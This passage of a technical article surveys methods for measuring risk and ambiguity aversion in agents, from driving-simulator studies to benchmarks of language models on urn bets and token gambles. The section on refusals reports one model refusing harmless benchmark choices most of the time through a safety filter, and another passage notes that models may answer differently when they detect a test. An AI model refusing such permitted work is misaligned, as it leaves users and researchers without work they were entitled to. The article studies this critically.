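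With square-root utility, the same two choices give different bounds. The refusal now requires p × √100 to be at least √35, so p is at least 0.59, and the acceptance requires p to be at most 0.67. An observer who knows that the envelope includes 0.5 can reject square-root utility, because it would make the agent's worst case better than its best guess of 0.5. The same argument rules out every utility function x^k with k below 0.66. But an agent with k between 0.66 and 0.87 and a single belief of 0.5 makes both choices without any aversion to ambiguity.

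An agent's choice of how much to do reveals more than a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the agent decides what share s of its effort to put into an uncertain task. Its payoff is 50 + 100s − 50s² on success and 50 − 50s² on failure, so s = 0 gives a sure 50 and s = 1 gives the usual 100 or 0. If the success probability is p, the expected payoff is 50 + 100ps − 50s², which is highest at s = p. If a risk-neutral agent chooses a share of 0.3, its worst-case success probability is therefore exactly 0.3.

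Singh and colleagues generalise this to more outcomes. At the agent's best action, no small change can raise the worst-case value. Some mixture of the worst-case distributions must therefore make the marginal expected payoff zero, unless the action is already at a limit, such as full braking. Of all the distributions that satisfy this condition, the observer finds the one that gives the observed action its lowest expected payoff. Every distribution in the envelope must give the action at least that payoff, so the observer rules out any that give less.

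The set that remains always contains the true envelope but may be larger. Singh and colleagues prove that, with enough observations, this set predicts the agent's actions exactly if the payoffs are known and strictly concave in the action, and the observed situations cover the whole range of interest. The set may still not shrink to the true envelope, because two different envelopes can lead to the same actions. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, about 20 observed actions brought the estimate close to the truth.

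### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues also put ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car carried on, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to provide data for fitting a model and another to test its predictions.

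Deleting models one action at a time is intractable when the driver plans several manoeuvres ahead. Singh and colleagues instead used maximum likelihood to estimate both the limits on each manoeuvre's probability and the weights the driver puts on distance, speed and smoothness. Their method allows for imperfect driving, but the estimated envelope may no longer contain the true one.

They compared the result with a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities. For each of the 51 segments in the test minute, they measured how far the predicted gap between the cars was from the actual one. The envelope model's average error was smaller for all ten drivers, by between 2.6% and 22.0%, with a mean of 10.6%. They discuss three drivers in detail:

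| Driver | Inferred probabilities for the leading car | Reduction in gap error | Reduction in speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Braking 0.5 to 0.85, acceleration unlikely | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 5 | Braking very unlikely, acceleration uncertain | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | Close to the true ones | 2.6% | −0.3% |

Driver 2 stayed about six car lengths behind, and driver 4 about three. In four segments, all with the cars far apart, the envelope model predicted driver 2's behavior less accurately than the risk-neutral model did. It predicted too much caution in three of them and gentler braking than the driver's in the fourth. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest collecting more than a minute of training data. When the cars were close, the envelope model correctly predicted braking, with a probability of about 0.89, while some of the risk-neutral model's predictions had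 the driver closing the gap further.

I don't think all of the improvement is evidence of worst-case planning. The risk-neutral model used fixed probabilities that the drivers had never seen, whereas the envelope model's probabilities were inferred from the drivers' actions. Driver 2's range for braking excludes the true value of 0.3, so this driver may simply have expected the leading car to brake a lot. A fairer comparison would include a risk-neutral model with one estimated probability for each manoeuvre. Driver 5 is harder to explain, because this driver often braked early, yet the inferred envelope implies a driver guarding mainly against the leading car speeding up, which would be a reason to stay close.

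### Choosing informative situations

An inferred envelope can be wide just because the observer has seen too little. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one participant's inferred envelope in an earlier version of the driving study covered almost every possible distribution. This should not count as evidence of extreme caution, because the observer starts with all distributions and many actions rule out no more of them.

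Their remedy is to let the tester influence which disturbance comes next. Each action tests the envelope in a direction that depends on how the action's payoffs vary across the outcomes. For each possible disturbance, the program predicts which directions the agent's next action is likely to test, and favours disturbances that lead to directions unlike those already tested. Chen and colleagues compared this active sampling with ordinary sampling on six randomly generated systems, with 30 runs of 100 steps for each method. Prediction errors fell faster with active sampling and varied less between runs.

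Their evidence from human drivers is weaker. Drivers changed their style between sessions, so Chen and colleagues could not compare the two methods directly and analysed a single continuous session instead. At the most informative moment, their method would have made the leading car accelerate with a probability of 0.42, close to the 0.4 listed for the original schedule. However, the schedule's three listed probabilities add up to 1.1, so at least one must be a misprint.

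Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, give the tester full control. She starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a payoff function with a risk measure. In each round, she sets the probabilities of the outcomes for every action and watches which action the agent picks. A candidate's regret is how much worse that action is than the candidate's own best action. The candidates' weights are then proportional to

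exp(−k × total regret)

where k controls how quickly the tester draws conclusions. Suppose the candidates are CVaR, the average over the worst fraction t of outcomes, with t = 71.4% and with t = 90%. They value a known even chance of 100 at 30 and 44.4. If the agent takes a sure 40 instead, the candidate with t = 90% has a regret of 4.4. With k = 0.5, its weight falls from one half to about 0.1.

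This question involves three payoffs (0, 40 and 100). Cheng and colleagues explain that two payoffs can't distinguish the candidates, because if every action pays either 100 or 0 with stated odds, both candidates pick the action with the higher chance of 100. They prove that with three or more payoffs, under mild conditions, any two different candidates choose differently in some environment.

In a simulation with 36 candidates, identifying the right one took up to 5,000 rounds with randomly chosen environments. It was much faster with environments designed so that the most likely candidates predicted different actions. In another test, the candidates were 21 CVaR levels, and the true level was halfway between two of them. The method still settled on a neighbouring level with the designed environments, but reached no decision with random ones. High confidence in a candidate is therefore not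 evidence that the list includes the right one.

Mistakes are a serious problem for methods that delete models. If an agent with a worst-case probability of 0.3 once refuses a sure 60 by accident, the observer deletes every model below 0.6, and no later choice restores them. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for random errors by updating a probability for each candidate after every answer. They cover a broader class of risk measures than Cheng and colleagues, and prove that the method converges on the right candidate roughly exponentially as the number of questions grows. They also keep the list of candidates finite, because different risk measures can rank all the available actions identically. Their example question states the distribution of losses for two portfolios. Like the environments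 of Cheng and colleagues, such questions reveal the agent's attitude to known odds, so a tester who wants to measure ambiguity aversion has to leave some odds unstated.

Other methods assume part of the agent's risk preferences. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) estimates the parameters of those preferences by gradient methods, but the observer must choose their form in advance. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a whole distribution of payoffs for each action but fix the risk measure in each run, so the risk measure in their fitted model does not measure the agent's caution.

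### What the actions leave open

Choices about a bet on success determine only the lower end of the range for the success probability, so the tester also needs a bet on failure to find the upper end. If a risk-neutral agent chooses a bet that pays 100 on failure over a sure 25, but takes a sure 35 over the same bet, its highest success probability is between 0.65 and 0.75. With three or more outcomes, the tester also needs actions with intermediate payoffs, because agents can agree on every two-outcome bet and still have different envelopes. If the available actions leave part of the envelope untested, the tester should report that part as unknown.

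Payoff and caution are harder to separate, because an expected payoff depends only on the products of probabilities and payoffs. Suppose a robot will give up trying to deliver a parcel for any sure payment above 30. It may value a delivery at 100 and plan on a success probability of 0.3, or value a delivery at 60 and believe the probability is 0.5. The tester can distinguish these cases by offering a choice between a certain delivery and various sure payments. The robot switches to the payment at 100 in the first case and at 60 in the second.

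Singh and colleagues try to separate the probabilities from the payoff weights without such choices. They first estimate the products of the two, then use the fact that the probabilities add up to one and require the payoff weights to do so too. This worked well in a simulation with 200 observed actions. Driver 5 shows how it can go wrong with real data. The estimated weight on falling too far behind was 0.23 in the risk-neutral model and 0.64 in the envelope model. The envelope model made better predictions, but that doesn't establish that it divided the driver's behaviour correctly between payoffs and caution.

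*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns generally that inferred payoffs can absorb beliefs and constraints that the observer left out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that payoffs can be identified exactly if the observer knows of a policy whose expected payoff is zero in every state. Standing still might be such a policy for the delivery robot, but knowing this wouldn't settle the parcel example, because both explanations are compatible with that zero payoff. The tester would still need to see what the robot chooses when delivery is certain.

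Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can produce the same envelope, as with the CVaR and maxmin agents in the earlier examples. A tester can separate them in the matched environments from the previous section by estimating one envelope with unknown odds and another with stated odds. Suppose the nominal probability is 0.5, and the range is 0.3 to 0.7 when the odds are unknown and 0.4 to 0.6 when the agent is told they are even. With unknown odds, the agent values a bet that pays 100 at 20 points below its expected value. Risk aversion accounts for 10 of those points, and ambiguity aversion for the other 10.

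The driving study can't make this split, since no driver learned the true probabilities. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the practice minute may have given drivers a good idea of the odds, in which case the study would concern risk. A second group that knew the odds would have helped settle this. Chen and colleagues assume that the envelope stays fixed, which is a related problem in long sessions because people learn as they drive. Fitting early and late driving separately would show whether the envelope narrows with experience.

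### Ranking two policies

If two policies have the same payoffs and risk attitudes, the one whose envelope contains the other's is more conservative. The data must show that the true envelopes are nested, not just their estimated outer limits. Suppose policy A's lowest success probability is between 0.35 and 0.45 and its highest is between 0.55 and 0.65. For policy B, these ranges are 0.25 to 0.33 and 0.68 to 0.75. A's envelope can't extend beyond 0.35 to 0.65, and B's must cover at least 0.33 to 0.68, so B is more conservative whatever the exact values are. If B's lowest probability could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.40, the ranking would be uncertain.

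In practice, one driver's envelope often doesn't contain another's. Driver 2's envelope gives braking a probability of at least 0.5, while driver 5's gives braking a very low probability, so neither envelope contains the other. Driver 2's envelope doesn't contain driver 4's either, although Singh and colleagues describe driver 2 as highly risk-averse and driver 4 as risk-neutral.

When inclusion fails, the tester can list the actions that matter and report the range of lowest expected payoffs consistent with each policy's choices. The next table gives these ranges for two risk-neutral policies. The first policy's lowest success probability is between 0.28 and 0.32, and its highest is between 0.48 and 0.52. The second policy's lowest is between 0.38 and 0.42, and its highest is between 0.68 and 0.72.

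| Action | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on success, 0 on failure | 28 to 32 | 38 to 42 |
| 80 on success, 20 on failure | 37 to 39 | 43 to 45 |
| 0 on success, 100 on failure | 48 to 52 | 28 to 32 |

The first policy assigns lower values to both actions that reward success, and the second assigns a lower value to the bet on failure. The last row matters only if the agents can bet on failure. To compare how conservative the policies are, the tester has to subtract each of these values from the action's value under that policy's nominal model. She needs other evidence, such as the training data, to know that model.

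The ranges include every weight consistent with the observed choices, but they don't account for sampling error. Suppose two policies each face 20 independent offers of a sure 40, and one takes the uncertain action 12 times and the other 8 times. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 offers each and the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 5, and the difference is strong evidence that the policies differ.

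Actions within one episode usually depend on each other, so the tester should resample whole episodes, re-estimate both envelopes each time and record the difference in value for each action. To compare training methods and not just two finished policies, she also has to resample the training runs.

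## Measuring language-model agents

A language model can answer questions about bets, so a tester can give it choice lists instead of inferring its preferences from how it drives. A model's answers need more checking than a person's, because its training data probably includes descriptions of the classic experiments, it may change its answer when the tester swaps the order of the options, and it may refuse to choose.

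### Two urns and a $30 prize

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Ellsberg's choice between two urns. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other holds 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. In their sample prompt, the model wins $30 if it draws red and nothing otherwise. They varied the prize and the wording, and listed the urns in random order. They tested Llama 3.1, Olmo3-7B and two sizes of Qwen3, some of them both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

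Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, which Tak and colleagues call far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. The version of Olmo3-7B without thinking mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns, so it seemed neutral at first.

When the odds were stated, the smaller Qwen3 in thinking mode chose between gambles and sure amounts almost exactly by expected value. A test using only stated odds would therefore have shown that the model was risk-neutral, but not that it preferred the known urn.

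Tak and colleagues also tested the effect of sadness, which reduces ambiguity aversion in people. The smaller Qwen3 chose the known urn slightly more often when the prompt told it to act sad, but less often, especially for large prizes, when they instead added a "sadness" signal to its internal activations. A tester should use the system prompt that the agent will have in deployment, since even an instruction to act sad can alter the result.

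### Why 100% doesn't measure strength

The share of choices for the known urn shows how often a model prefers that urn, but not how much it would give up to have it. Tak and colleagues also had the models pick the most likely next word at every step, which removes random variation, so a tiny preference is enough to produce the same answer every time. The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the share among people partly reflects how many of them are averse to ambiguity.

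All five agents in the next table would choose the urn with 25 red balls every time red wins:

| Agent | Matching probability, red | Matching probability, black | Chooses known urn when black wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, breaks ties in favour of the known urn | 0.50 | 0.50 | Always |
| Slightly averse | 0.49 | 0.49 | Always |
| Maxmin, range 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Always |
| Maxmin, thinks any mix possible | 0 | 0 | Always |
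| Neutral, expects 40% red | 0.40 | 0.60 | Never |

Tak and colleagues describe only bets on red, so their results don't rule out the last row. The first row is also a serious possibility. A neutral model that assigns equal probability to both colours is indifferent between the urns, and it may break the tie by picking the one whose odds it can calculate.

The tester can measure strength by keeping the prize and the unknown urn the same and varying the number of red balls in the known urn from 0 to 50. If a model prefers the unknown urn to a known urn with 14 red balls, but prefers a known urn with 16 red balls to the unknown urn, its matching probability is about 0.30. The tester then repeats the list of choices with black as the winning colour. Each ball changes the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, which is too coarse to separate the first two rows, but an urn of 1,000 balls would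 be fine enough.

### Insurance claims and urn gambles

Helzner tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two tasks. In the insurance task, the model compared two to four claims from a pool of 30 and chose one to investigate. The outcome was how many of two investigators agreed with the choice. The other task used 30 urn gambles with payouts from $0 to $3, some with known odds and others with moderately or highly ambiguous odds. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is.

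Helzner estimated each model's sensitivity, meaning how reliably its choices followed expected utility. On the urn gambles, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. The probability of a downward trend was 98% for the urn gambles and 99% for the insurance claims. For Claude, the probabilities were 77% and 56%, and Helzner treats both results as inconclusive. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only drops of roughly half or more. On the urn gambles, Claude's estimates rose and fell as the temperature increased, and the range of plausible trends included no change.

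Helzner states that none of this shows anything about ambiguity aversion, which the statistical model can't separate from distorted beliefs or noise. The analysis also pools the gambles with known and unknown odds. The two-stage procedure is another obstacle, because the models first wrote a short assessment of each gamble and then chose between the assessments. If an assessment describes an unknown mix as "about even", the ambiguity is gone before the model chooses. A tester could check for this by also letting the model choose from the original descriptions.

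### What stated even odds reveal

A much larger benchmark from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, described in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), measures only attitudes to risk, because it states the odds. Models chose between a 50:50 gamble for 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

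The gamble's expected value is 10, but Mikaelson and colleagues call an estimated certainty equivalent of 9.49 perfect risk neutrality, probably because the sure amounts rise in steps of one token. A risk-neutral model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9, and takes the sure amount when it is exactly 10, gets an estimate of about 9.5. A slightly risk-averse model with the utility function x^0.87 gets the same estimate, because its actual certainty equivalent is just above 9. The benchmark therefore shows that GPT-5.6 is close to risk neutral, but it can't detect a small risk premium.

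Other models were more cautious, and for some it mattered who would receive the tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

A tester who only has Opus 5 or Kimi K3 play for itself would underestimate how cautious it is when playing for a user. The stakes also matter. As the expected value of a money gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Opus 5's risk premium grew from about 5% of that value to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's grew from zero to about 8%.

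Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, most of all when the payoff was its own autonomy. In that scenario, it could either make 14 out of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. It chose the guaranteed 14, although the gamble averages 45. In its explanation, it wrote that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake, and that a framework prone to errors is unreliable.

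Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such explanations may not give the real reasons. But if this one does, the choice isn't evidence of risk aversion, because the model would have turned down the prize even if it were certain. Offering it a choice between a certain 14 and a certain 80 would show whether that is true.

These results don't show what the newer models would do with unknown odds. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have become more stable because they increasingly calculate the expected value and act on it. With an unknown urn, the model has to choose a probability before it can do that calculation. The smaller Qwen3 follows expected value when the odds are stated but still avoids the unknown urn.

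### Perceived danger and action

A cautious model may see more danger than others or react more strongly to the same danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these explanations with six models and 100 people. The tasks were to steer a drone in uncertain wind, assign urgency levels to patients and divide money between investments. In each task, the participant rated the risk and then chose one of five actions, ranging from cautious to bold. The researchers measured attitude as the average boldness across all levels of rated risk.

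Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33 and wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that most of the models have a stable attitude, but six models are too few to say how common exceptions are.

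Sun and colleagues' measure of risk attitude may also capture ambiguity aversion, because the participants had to infer the conditions from incomplete information. An ambiguity-averse model could give a higher risk rating, or give the same rating and act more cautiously. Rerunning the drone task with the exact odds of each wind condition stated would show how much of a model's caution depends on missing information.

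### Odds in words

Agents often receive odds as words such as "likely", which don't give an exact probability. To find out whether this vagueness makes a model more cautious, the tester needs its matching probabilities for a bet that the likely event happens and for a bet that it doesn't. Asking the model what percentage it associates with "likely" doesn't measure that effect.

Suppose a model values a bet on an event at 0.60 and a bet against it at 0.25. The total is 0.85, which is 0.15 less than the two bets together would pay. A model that treats "likely" as exactly 60% would answer 0.60 and 0.40. Both models give the same value for the first bet, so a test without the second would miss the difference. Replacing "likely" with "a 60% chance" tests whether the shortfall disappears when the odds are exact.

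### Puzzles the model has read about

Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may pick the known urn because it has memorized the usual answer. The tester can check this by changing the numbers so that the usual answer is wrong. For example, one urn has 25 red balls out of 50, and the other has between 30 and 50 red balls out of 50. The second urn gives at least a 60% chance of red, so even the most pessimistic maxmin agent should choose it. A model that still picks the 50:50 urn may be repeating the usual answer or reacting to words such as "unspecified".

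The reverse check keeps the structure of the puzzle but changes its appearance. The tester might let the model bet on an on-time delivery by either a courier that delivered 500 of its last 1,000 parcels on time or a new courier with no record. She also needs to offer bets on a late delivery, because the model may expect new couriers to be worse. If the matching probabilities are much lower with urns than with couriers, familiarity with the puzzle may explain part of the aversion.

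### Wording and option order

Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote their token gamble in 37 ways that kept the same information, and in 31 other ways that added a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a financial advisor would review the answer. They also varied the order of the options, the answer format and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together.

The paper's table gives each model's variation in tokens, so a lower number means a more stable model. Across repeats of the same prompt, the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent was 0.312 for Opus 5 and below 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the others. Swapping the order of the options moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, about as much as its valuation for itself falls below the expected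 value (0.90). A ranking based on one order could therefore be wrong.

Asking every question in both orders deals with this problem and also exposes models like Olmo3-7B, whose answers depend on the order itself. The tester should also paraphrase each question several ways, because repeating one prompt 50 times shows how steady the model is on that prompt but not how it would answer a different wording. The reasoning settings should stay fixed too, because the older GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they explained their reasoning before answering.

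### Refusals

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every time it had to choose for itself in the token game, and 69% of the time when choosing for a person with no money attached. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls.

Mikaelson and colleagues' results cast doubt on their introduction's description of these refusals as extreme risk aversion. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter, with no reason given. Refusing also doesn't secure the sure amount, so it isn't the cautious option.

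Counting refusals as cautious choices can make a neutral model look extremely averse. Suppose a neutral model refuses 60% of questions. If the tester counts each refusal as a choice of the known lottery, the model seems to prefer that lottery most of the time, even when its chance of winning is zero. The model's estimated matching probability then falls to the lowest value on the list, although the answers it gave imply 0.5.

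Leaving out the refusals can also bias the result if the model refuses mainly when one option looks bad. It is safer to report the range of results possible if the model had chosen an option each time it refused. Suppose a model takes the unknown bet 9 times out of 20, takes a known 40% chance 5 times and refuses 6 times. The share for the unknown bet is 64% without the refusals, but it could be from 45% to 75% depending on what the model would have chosen instead of refusing. Because this range includes one half, we can't tell from these answers whether the model's matching probability is above or below 0.4.

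Researchers should report the refusal rate separately. An agent that refuses too often is a problem for its user, but training it to accept worse odds may not fix this.

### Prizes that never arrive

A model doesn't receive the tokens or dollars in a prompt, so its choices may not show what it would do if they had real consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that the tokens would determine things such as extra computing power, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour or money for a person, though these consequences were also only described in the prompt. Of the 42 comparisons that met their quality criteria, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious.

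A tester can make the prize real within a task. For example, she can run the bet and, if the agent wins, give it 20 extra searches for a research question that it then has to answer. The agent's matching probability doesn't depend on how much it values the searches, as long as it wants them. So she should first check that it prefers getting the searches for sure to getting none, and a 60% chance of them to a 40% chance.

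### From answers to actions with tools

An agent may accept unknown odds in a questionnaire but avoid them when it uses tools, or the reverse. Mikaelson and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that models' stated preferences don't correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents. They also warn that answers may be especially unreliable when a model can detect that it is being tested.

To compare answers with actions, the tester can put the same bet into a working task. Suppose the agent has to retrieve a file and can use either of two servers. One has a log of 1,000 requests, half of them successful, and the other has a log of two, one of them successful. The servers cost the same and take the same time, and the agent gets one attempt. The tester varies the first server's success rate until the agent switches servers, then compares that rate with the agent's answer to the same question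 in words.

The limit of one attempt matters because an agent that will need the servers again also learns from trying the unfamiliar one. Even an ambiguity-averse agent may then choose it. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to send free test requests unless the tester wants to measure how much it will spend on information.

### A protocol for language-model agents

The following protocol combines these checks. It uses a log of 900 past replies from a web service, each fast, medium or slow. A program will draw one reply at random, and the agent can bet on its speed. The tester fixes the log in advance and tells the agent so.

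1. Write three versions. In the first, the agent knows that the log contains 300 replies of each kind. In the second, it knows that the program will first pick one of three logs with equal probability, each with 600 replies of one kind and 150 of each of the others. In the third, the agent knows only that the log contains all three kinds.
2. In each version, offer six bets, one on each kind and one on each pair of kinds. Compare every bet with stated chances of the same prize, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points.
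3. Ask each question in a new session, in both orders and in five paraphrases. At least one paraphrase should replace the log with something unrelated, such as parcels or weather.
4. Add questions with an obvious answer and the changed urn puzzle in which the unknown urn is better. Record refusals separately.
5. Repeat the first and third versions as tasks with tools, using a prize that the agent can spend.

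The first three steps need 3,780 questions (3 versions × 6 bets × 21 stated chances × 2 orders × 5 paraphrases). Asking each question five times brings the total to 18,900, about as many as Mikaelson and colleagues put to Opus 5. For each bet, the matching probability is the stated chance at which the agent picks the bet half the time. The tester should also report how gradually the agent switches. In the benchmark, most models switched abruptly, but Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several tasks.

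The next table gives results for an invented agent. The last two columns are the earlier indexes of ambiguity aversion (b) and insensitivity to likelihood (a).

| Version | Average for one kind | Average for a pair | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-stage, stated odds | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Unknown odds | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Stated odds, with tools | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
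| Unknown odds, with tools | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The agent handles stated odds correctly, so it understands the questions. Its b is 0.18 with unknown odds and 0.04 in the two-stage version, so at most 0.14 of the 0.18 is due to missing information. With tools, b rises to 0.30, so the questionnaire alone would have underestimated how cautious the agent is when it acts. General distrust of the tools doesn't explain the increase, because the agent remains neutral when it uses them with stated odds.

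To compare two agents, the tester should calculate b separately for each paraphrase. Suppose the first agent's values are 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24, averaging 0.18, and the second agent's values have the same spread around an average of 0.22. If the agents answered different paraphrases, the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.03 and could easily be chance. If they answered the same paraphrases and the second agent's b was 0.03 to 0.05 higher on each, the evidence that the second agent is more averse is much stronger.

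## Judging whether a rule is more cautious than the evidence warrants

An agent's degree of conservatism doesn't show whether it is too cautious. A risk-neutral maxmin agent that puts the probability of success between 0.3 and 0.7 values the ambiguous action at 30 instead of 50. The agent loses nothing from the lower valuation unless it leads to a different choice, in which case the loss depends on the alternative.

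### Price and protection

The usual measure of this loss is the price of robustness, the performance that a robust solution gives up in the nominal scenario. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) credits this measure to Bertsimas and Sim. The benefit is the value added in the worst case. If the maxmin agent takes a sure 40 over the ambiguous action, it gives up 10 under the nominal model (50 − 40) and gains 10 in the worst case (40 − 30).

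The next table compares the maxmin agent with one that trusts the nominal model, for different sure amounts. The last column assumes that the success probability is either 0.3 or 0.5, and shows how likely 0.3 must be for the cautious choice to be better on average.

| Sure amount | Maxmin choice | Price | Protection | Break-even chance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ambiguous action | 0 | 0 | No difference |
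| 31 | Sure amount | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 40 | Sure amount | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 49 | Sure amount | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 60 | Sure amount | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The agent values the ambiguous action at 30 in every row, so it is equally conservative throughout, but the expected value it gives up ranges from 0 to 19. Taking the sure 31 is hard to defend, since it makes sense only if the worst case is nearly certain. Taking the sure 49 gives up little expected value in return for protection against the worst case. If the sure amount were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the agent would give up an average of only 2 per decision, even though it values the ambiguous action 20 lower. A tester should therefore report the expected value given up over realistic alternatives as well as the drop in the action's value.

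The expected payoff the agent gives up by taking the sure 40 also depends on the true probability. If that probability is 0.7, the agent gives up 30 instead of the 10 calculated under the nominal model.

Designers can trace the trade-off by varying the radius. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) does this for the placement of assets, averaging over five random seeds. Raising the radius from 0 to 0.8 improved the worst-case score by 18.3%, from 0.261 to 0.309, and lowered placement quality by 10.7%. Radii up to 0.2 made no detectable difference. According to the paper, a radius of 0.4 captures most of the gain while lowering quality by 2.1%, but that radius raised the worst-case score only to 0.271, about a fifth of the gain. The worst-case score rose almost as much per point of quality lost above 0.4 as below it, so these numbers are weak evidence for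 the diminishing returns the paper describes.

### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed a different standard, minimax regret, in 1951. An action's regret under a model is the highest expected payoff available under that model minus the action's own expected payoff. The rule picks the action whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

Suppose the choice is again between the ambiguous action and a sure 40. An agent who takes the ambiguous action misses out on at most 10, when the success probability is 0.3 and the action is worth 30. An agent who takes the sure 40 misses out on up to 30, when the probability is 0.7 and the ambiguous action is worth 70. A minimax-regret agent therefore picks the ambiguous action. This agent would take the sure amount only if it were above 50, as would a neutral agent with a belief of 0.5. The maxmin agent switches at 30. The minimax-regret and maxmin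 agents have the same utility function and ambiguity set, so caution depends on the criterion as well as the set.

The gap widens as the set of possible success probabilities grows. If any probability is possible, a maxmin agent prefers a sure 1 to the ambiguous action, even though the largest regret is 99 for the sure 1 and only 1 for the ambiguous action. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that a worst-case guarantee becomes vacuous when even the best achievable worst case is very bad.

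Minimax regret has an awkward feature of its own. Suppose the agent can also bet on failure:

| Action | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.7 | Largest regret, first two actions | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on success | 30 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Sure 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 on failure | 70 | 30 | Not available | 40 |

When the third action is available, an agent that can't randomise switches from the bet on success to the sure 40, even though it doesn't take the new bet. A tester could therefore record the same agent as neutral or cautious, depending on which other options were on offer. A maxmin agent takes the sure 40 with or without the third action.

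### Choosing a radius by statistical coverage

When designers choose the radius by confidence level, the set should shrink as data accumulate. If 10 of 20 trials succeed, the standard 95% interval for the success probability runs from 0.28 to 0.72, so the range from 0.3 to 0.7 suits an agent with about that much data. With 50 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to 0.40 to 0.60, and an agent that still uses 0.3 to 0.7 is more cautious than the 95% standard requires.

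Coverage takes far more data when the uncertainty has many dimensions. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a controller that steers a system while random disturbances push it off course. The controller plans for the worst distribution of disturbances within a Wasserstein radius r of the data. Martin and Belgioioso compare its true expected cost with that of an ideal controller that knows the true distribution, so their price doesn't rely on the nominal model. If the set contains the true distribution, the extra cost, as a fraction of the ideal controller's cost, is at most

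2r × (2β + r)/σ²

Here β is the largest standard deviation of the disturbances in the data, in any direction, and σ is the smallest true standard deviation. If both are 1, the limit is 4% for a radius r of 0.01, 42% for 0.1 and 600% for 1. The limit grows roughly in proportion to r when r is small and to r² when r is large. The simulated disturbances have 14 dimensions, so halving a small radius without losing the coverage guarantee takes about 2^14, or 16,000, times as much data.

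In the simulations, the limit often held even when the true distribution lay outside the set, probably because the controller's expected cost depends only on the variances and covariances of the disturbances. A set that has to cover the whole distribution also protects against errors that can't affect this cost, so requiring full coverage can make the controller more cautious than necessary.

### Choosing a radius by performance on new data

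Designers can also try several radii on data that the agent hasn't seen and keep the one that performs best. The best radius depends on how much data the agent learned from, so a radius that is sensible at first can become excessive as the agent gets more data. With 50 or 100 samples, Martin and Belgioioso found that a small radius lowered the controller's true cost, because it kept the controller from relying on quirks of the sample. With larger samples, up to 50,000, every increase in the radius raised the cost.

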